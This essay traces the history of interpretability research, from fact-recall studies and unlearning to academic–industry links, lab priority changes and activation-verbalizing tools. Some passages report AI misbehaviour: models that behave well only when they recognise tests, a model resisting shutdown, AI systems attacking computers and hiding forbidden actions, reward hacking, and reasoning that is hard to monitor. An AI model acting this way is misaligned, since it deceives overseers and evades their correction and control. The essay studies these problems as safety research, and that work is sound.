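Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up a fact. They chose a simple case, in which a model recalls an athlete's sport from the athlete's name. They narrowed the lookup down to a few early MLP layers but couldn't reduce it to steps that a person could follow. If a network has simply memorised a list of unrelated names and their sports, there may be no explanation shorter than the list itself.

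In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap asked the easier question of what each neuron contributes to the answer. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. However, those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it through several paths that people can interpret. So a fact can be spread across a network and still be understood. Their work doesn't explain how a name activates the right neurons, which Nanda and colleagues had tried and failed to explain.

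### Does unlearning remove anything?

If a model has several paths to a fact, blocking one may hide the fact without removing it. This matters for unlearning, which tries to rid a model of hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

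Shone and Dunlap studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the forgetting carried over to new questions, it seemed to work like a backdoor, with a trigger that makes the model answer badly. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, especially if an attacker can retrain the model.

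Better localisation may still help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to retrain to make it forget a fact. When the retrained parts were those that look up the fact, the forgetting was more robust to changes in the question's format, and harder to undo with further training, than when parts were chosen mainly by their effect on the output. Hase and colleagues had shown that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but they had left open whether a more detailed account of the mechanism would be a better one.

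Anthropic has also tried deciding in advance where a model stores dangerous knowledge. Training steers it into a chosen subset of the model's parameters, which developers can then remove.

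## How did university tools reach the interpretability teams of AI companies?

University groups and company teams both worked on fact editing, and used and criticised each other's results. They had much less contact a few years earlier. Mechanistic interpretability began at a company in 2020 with the study of image classifiers, and its founder chose the name to distinguish it from the best-known academic tool of the time.

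### A name meant to exclude saliency maps

Chris Olah, who had led the work on *Feature Visualization* at Google Brain, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" after moving to OpenAI. It first appeared in the Circuits articles, a series that ran in *Distill* from March 2020 to April 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah has confirmed more than once that he meant the name to distinguish this work from saliency methods. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, and experiments such as the randomization tests had made many researchers sceptical of them.

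The articles studied features, such as a unit that detects curves, and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, for example, the weights into a car detector show that it responds to windows in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheels in the lower part. These weights describe how the unit responds to any photograph, whereas a saliency map explains a single prediction by marking pixels. To show that certain units detected curves, the researchers combined several kinds of evidence, including synthesised images and photographs from the dataset. They also set the weights of an artificial circuit by hand and found that it behaved similarly to the learned one.

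So the new programme rejected one academic tool, gradient-based attribution, but relied on another. Its synthesised images came from an improved version of activation maximization, which Erhan and colleagues had introduced in Montreal. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that gradient-based attribution has since returned to mechanistic interpretability, as in attribution patching.

Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, where they switched from image classifiers to language models in 2021. That year they published the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, comparing it to reverse-engineering a compiled program into human-readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the approach new and important in computer vision, but academics in language processing had been studying neurons, layers and attention heads since about 2016.

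### Who reinvented what?

By 2020, the academics had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, and a track at the main language-processing conference. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability seldom met them there. Many of these researchers came from outside language processing, often because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Popular tutorials began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily miss the earlier debates about probes and attention.

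When the newcomers started publishing at conferences, language-processing researchers complained that they were presenting old ideas as new. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion welcomed one paper on reading and controlling a model's representations, but objected that it left out about five years of related work.

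The clearest example is a guide to the field that Neel Nanda wrote in 2022. It classed activation patching as mechanistic but ROME, the fact-editing method that relied on patching, as not. It also credited patching to the ROME paper, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it on neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the label had come to depend on who did the work. They distinguish four uses of "mechanistic":

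- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
- any research by the community that grew up around the term
- any interpretability research at all

The 2020 study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues is mechanistic in the first sense but not in the third. A new correlational probe from someone in the mechanistic interpretability community could be mechanistic in the third sense but not in the first.

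Saphra and Wiegreffe work in language processing themselves, and much of their evidence about the dispute consists of social media posts. The misplaced credit for patching is easy to check, but it shows that the guide overlooked earlier work, not that people copied it. Two groups studying the same models could easily have arrived at similar methods. Many academics also overlooked the forums, and their conferences' restrictions on preprints discouraged outsiders from submitting.

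The newcomers also made contributions. The work on induction heads went further than academic studies of single heads, and circuits gave researchers a unit of analysis between a single component and a whole model. Concern about AI risk led researchers to ask new questions, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, and charities gave millions of dollars in grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the new community with much of the field's popularity.

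Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the clash as eventually productive. They note that researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method, although probing is much older than the term. Their account relies partly on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it isn't fully independent. Their literature search shows how easily the communities could overlook each other's work. For 2024, the Web of Science database listed 960 works on interpretable machine learning and only 23 on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning. The second number leaves out much of the field because much of it was published on blogs.

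### People, papers and software

Universities and companies were never completely separate. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* came largely from Google Brain, where Adebayo worked on it as a resident. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and concept activation vectors also came from Google. So company researchers were developing and testing saliency methods while Olah was building an alternative. Sharing an employer may have helped sceptical results spread, but that is a guess.

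Researchers' later moves between groups are easier to trace. Samuel Marks, who studied truth probes with Max Tegmark and worked in David Bau's group at Northeastern, joined Anthropic. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels led the comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with probes at MIT, then Kantamneni went to Anthropic and Engels to Google DeepMind. Researchers have also moved from companies to universities. Martin Wattenberg, who helped develop concept activation vectors at Google, is now at Harvard.

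Atticus Geiger, who developed causal abstraction at Stanford, is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. So is Jack Merullo, who studied at Brown with Ellie Pavlick, a co-author of the paper on BERT's supposed pipeline. Both contributed to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which describes probes that detect when a model is gaming its reward instead of doing the task. Researchers who move to a company can bring their tools with them, but they may also work on something else, so these probes aren't evidence that Goodfire uses causal abstraction.

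Goodfire also employs Cammarata, who worked on the Circuits articles at OpenAI and led the recent return to neurons. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The link between people and tools is stronger at Transluce. Its co-founder Sarah Schwettmann had co-authored MILAN, the MIT method for describing a unit in words, before Transluce released its own neuron descriptions. Her co-founder, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, had helped train a model to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes a plan to train a larger model on many experiments, so that people can ask it about another model's behaviour.

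Joint papers have also become common. The list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard and MIT, a collaboration that would have seemed unlikely during the dispute over credit.

Shared software made academic methods easier to adopt. Stanford's pyvene lets a researcher specify which activations to change and how, including swaps along directions found by a learned rotation, without rewriting the model. Northeastern's nnsight lets a researcher use a few lines of ordinary code to read or replace an activation while the model runs. The same code can run remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded facility that hosts open models too large for most university computers. It is harder to tell how much these libraries influenced company teams, which mostly use internal software for their own models.

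Companies now also release tools to universities. For example, Anthropic has published code and pre-trained lenses for open models, so academic groups can test these tools without access to Claude.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks. The team was disappointed with the results of attempts at full reverse-engineering, including its own, and most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments.

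The team recommended starting with the simplest method that might work. Its list includes probing and steering, which have academic roots. It also includes changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, which need no access to the model's internals.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations or subtracts one from them. Suppose a prompt that looks like a test gives the activation (3, 1), and a similar prompt that looks like real use gives (1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is the steering vector. Subtracting it from a new activation of (4, 2) gives (2, 2), which should make the model less likely to act as if it were being tested. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect steering vectors to earlier research on word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

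Google DeepMind's main example was an experiment by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly 0% of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When the team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, despite years of work on them. A side effect of steering could also change the rate, so researchers have to check that the vector affects only awareness of testing.

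The team still considered sparse autoencoders (SAEs) useful for making unexpected discoveries. But it regretted spending much of 2024 reducing the error in how they reconstruct activations, because nobody knew how small that error had to be before an SAE became useful.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that asking how research will be useful discourages the curiosity behind major discoveries, and argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The post's example gives the objection some support, because the work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. The post acknowledges this and says Lindsey uses concrete tasks mainly to check results at the end. It also argues that exploration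 makes sense for Lindsey's team because they have early access to new models and good judgement about what to pursue.

### Anthropic's change a year later

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had hoped that researchers would understand how AI systems work internally before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had changed its priorities substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these work together. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

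Google DeepMind had stressed the limited progress of reverse-engineering, while Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what newer models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was thinking, which its written answer may not reveal.

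When Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, the team read the model's reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Clarifying the prompt fixed the problem, so the team didn't need to look inside the model. This is a good reason to try easy methods first, but reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters.

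Lindsey therefore wants better monitoring of activations. The academic tools best suited to this are probes, which Anthropic already uses to catch misuse, and lenses for reading the middle layers. Newer methods, which describe activations in words, suit investigations where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

### Descent and resemblance

Some of these tools have a documented academic ancestor. Others merely resemble earlier work.

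| Current tool | Earlier work | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's J++ lens | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Ayonrinde and Lindsey name it as part of their method |
| Probes that monitor models | Probing classifiers | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the adoption |
| Transluce's neuron descriptions | MILAN | Schwettmann worked on both |
| Attribution patching | Gradient times input | Nearly the same formula |
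| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Sparse word vectors | Similar method and aim |

The first row has the strongest evidence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey credit the change to the R-lens, so the Berlin method reached Anthropic through a forum post. The last row shows only a close resemblance. In 2018, academics had already trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors to make their dimensions easier to understand. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this as one of several precedents, but the similarity alone doesn't show where Anthropic got the idea.

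Natural language autoencoders are a harder case. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the main difficulty, which is that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check a description of it. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model together. One, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into text, and the other, the reconstructor R, tries to recover h from the text alone:

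minimise ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The structure is like that of a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of a list of active features. A gradient can't pass through a choice of words, so the researchers train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the new tool than with other methods, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. However, the tool's training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a false detail may survive if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

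Several earlier methods had also put activations into words. Patchscopes, from researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University, and SelfIE, from Columbia, paste an activation into a prompt that asks a model to describe it. This is activation patching with a different purpose, and it requires no training. But an ordinary model hasn't been trained to interpret activations inserted this way, so *LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trained a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, researchers might tell a model to talk like a pirate, save its activations, and train the decoder to answer questions about how the model will talk.

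*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places all these methods in one family and identifies the main difference, which is that Anthropic's method needs no labelled answers. It is trained by reconstruction instead, a substantial change. Adam Pearce co-authored both Patchscopes and the Anthropic paper, so some experience carried over from one project to the next.

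*LatentQA* describes its decoder as a more expressive probe, so the old worry about expressive probes applies to it too. Hewitt and Liang's small network could memorise random tags, and a verbalizer is a whole language model that can guess a great deal from a few clues. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether a verbalizer's descriptions reveal anything special about the target model.

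Anthropic's tool can identify a user's likely occupation from a model's activations, but another model might infer it just as well from the conversation. Giving a second model the conversation without the activations would test this. The same control is useful for evaluation awareness, because an outside reader may notice that a scenario looks artificial even if the target model did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt and using different interpretability tools.
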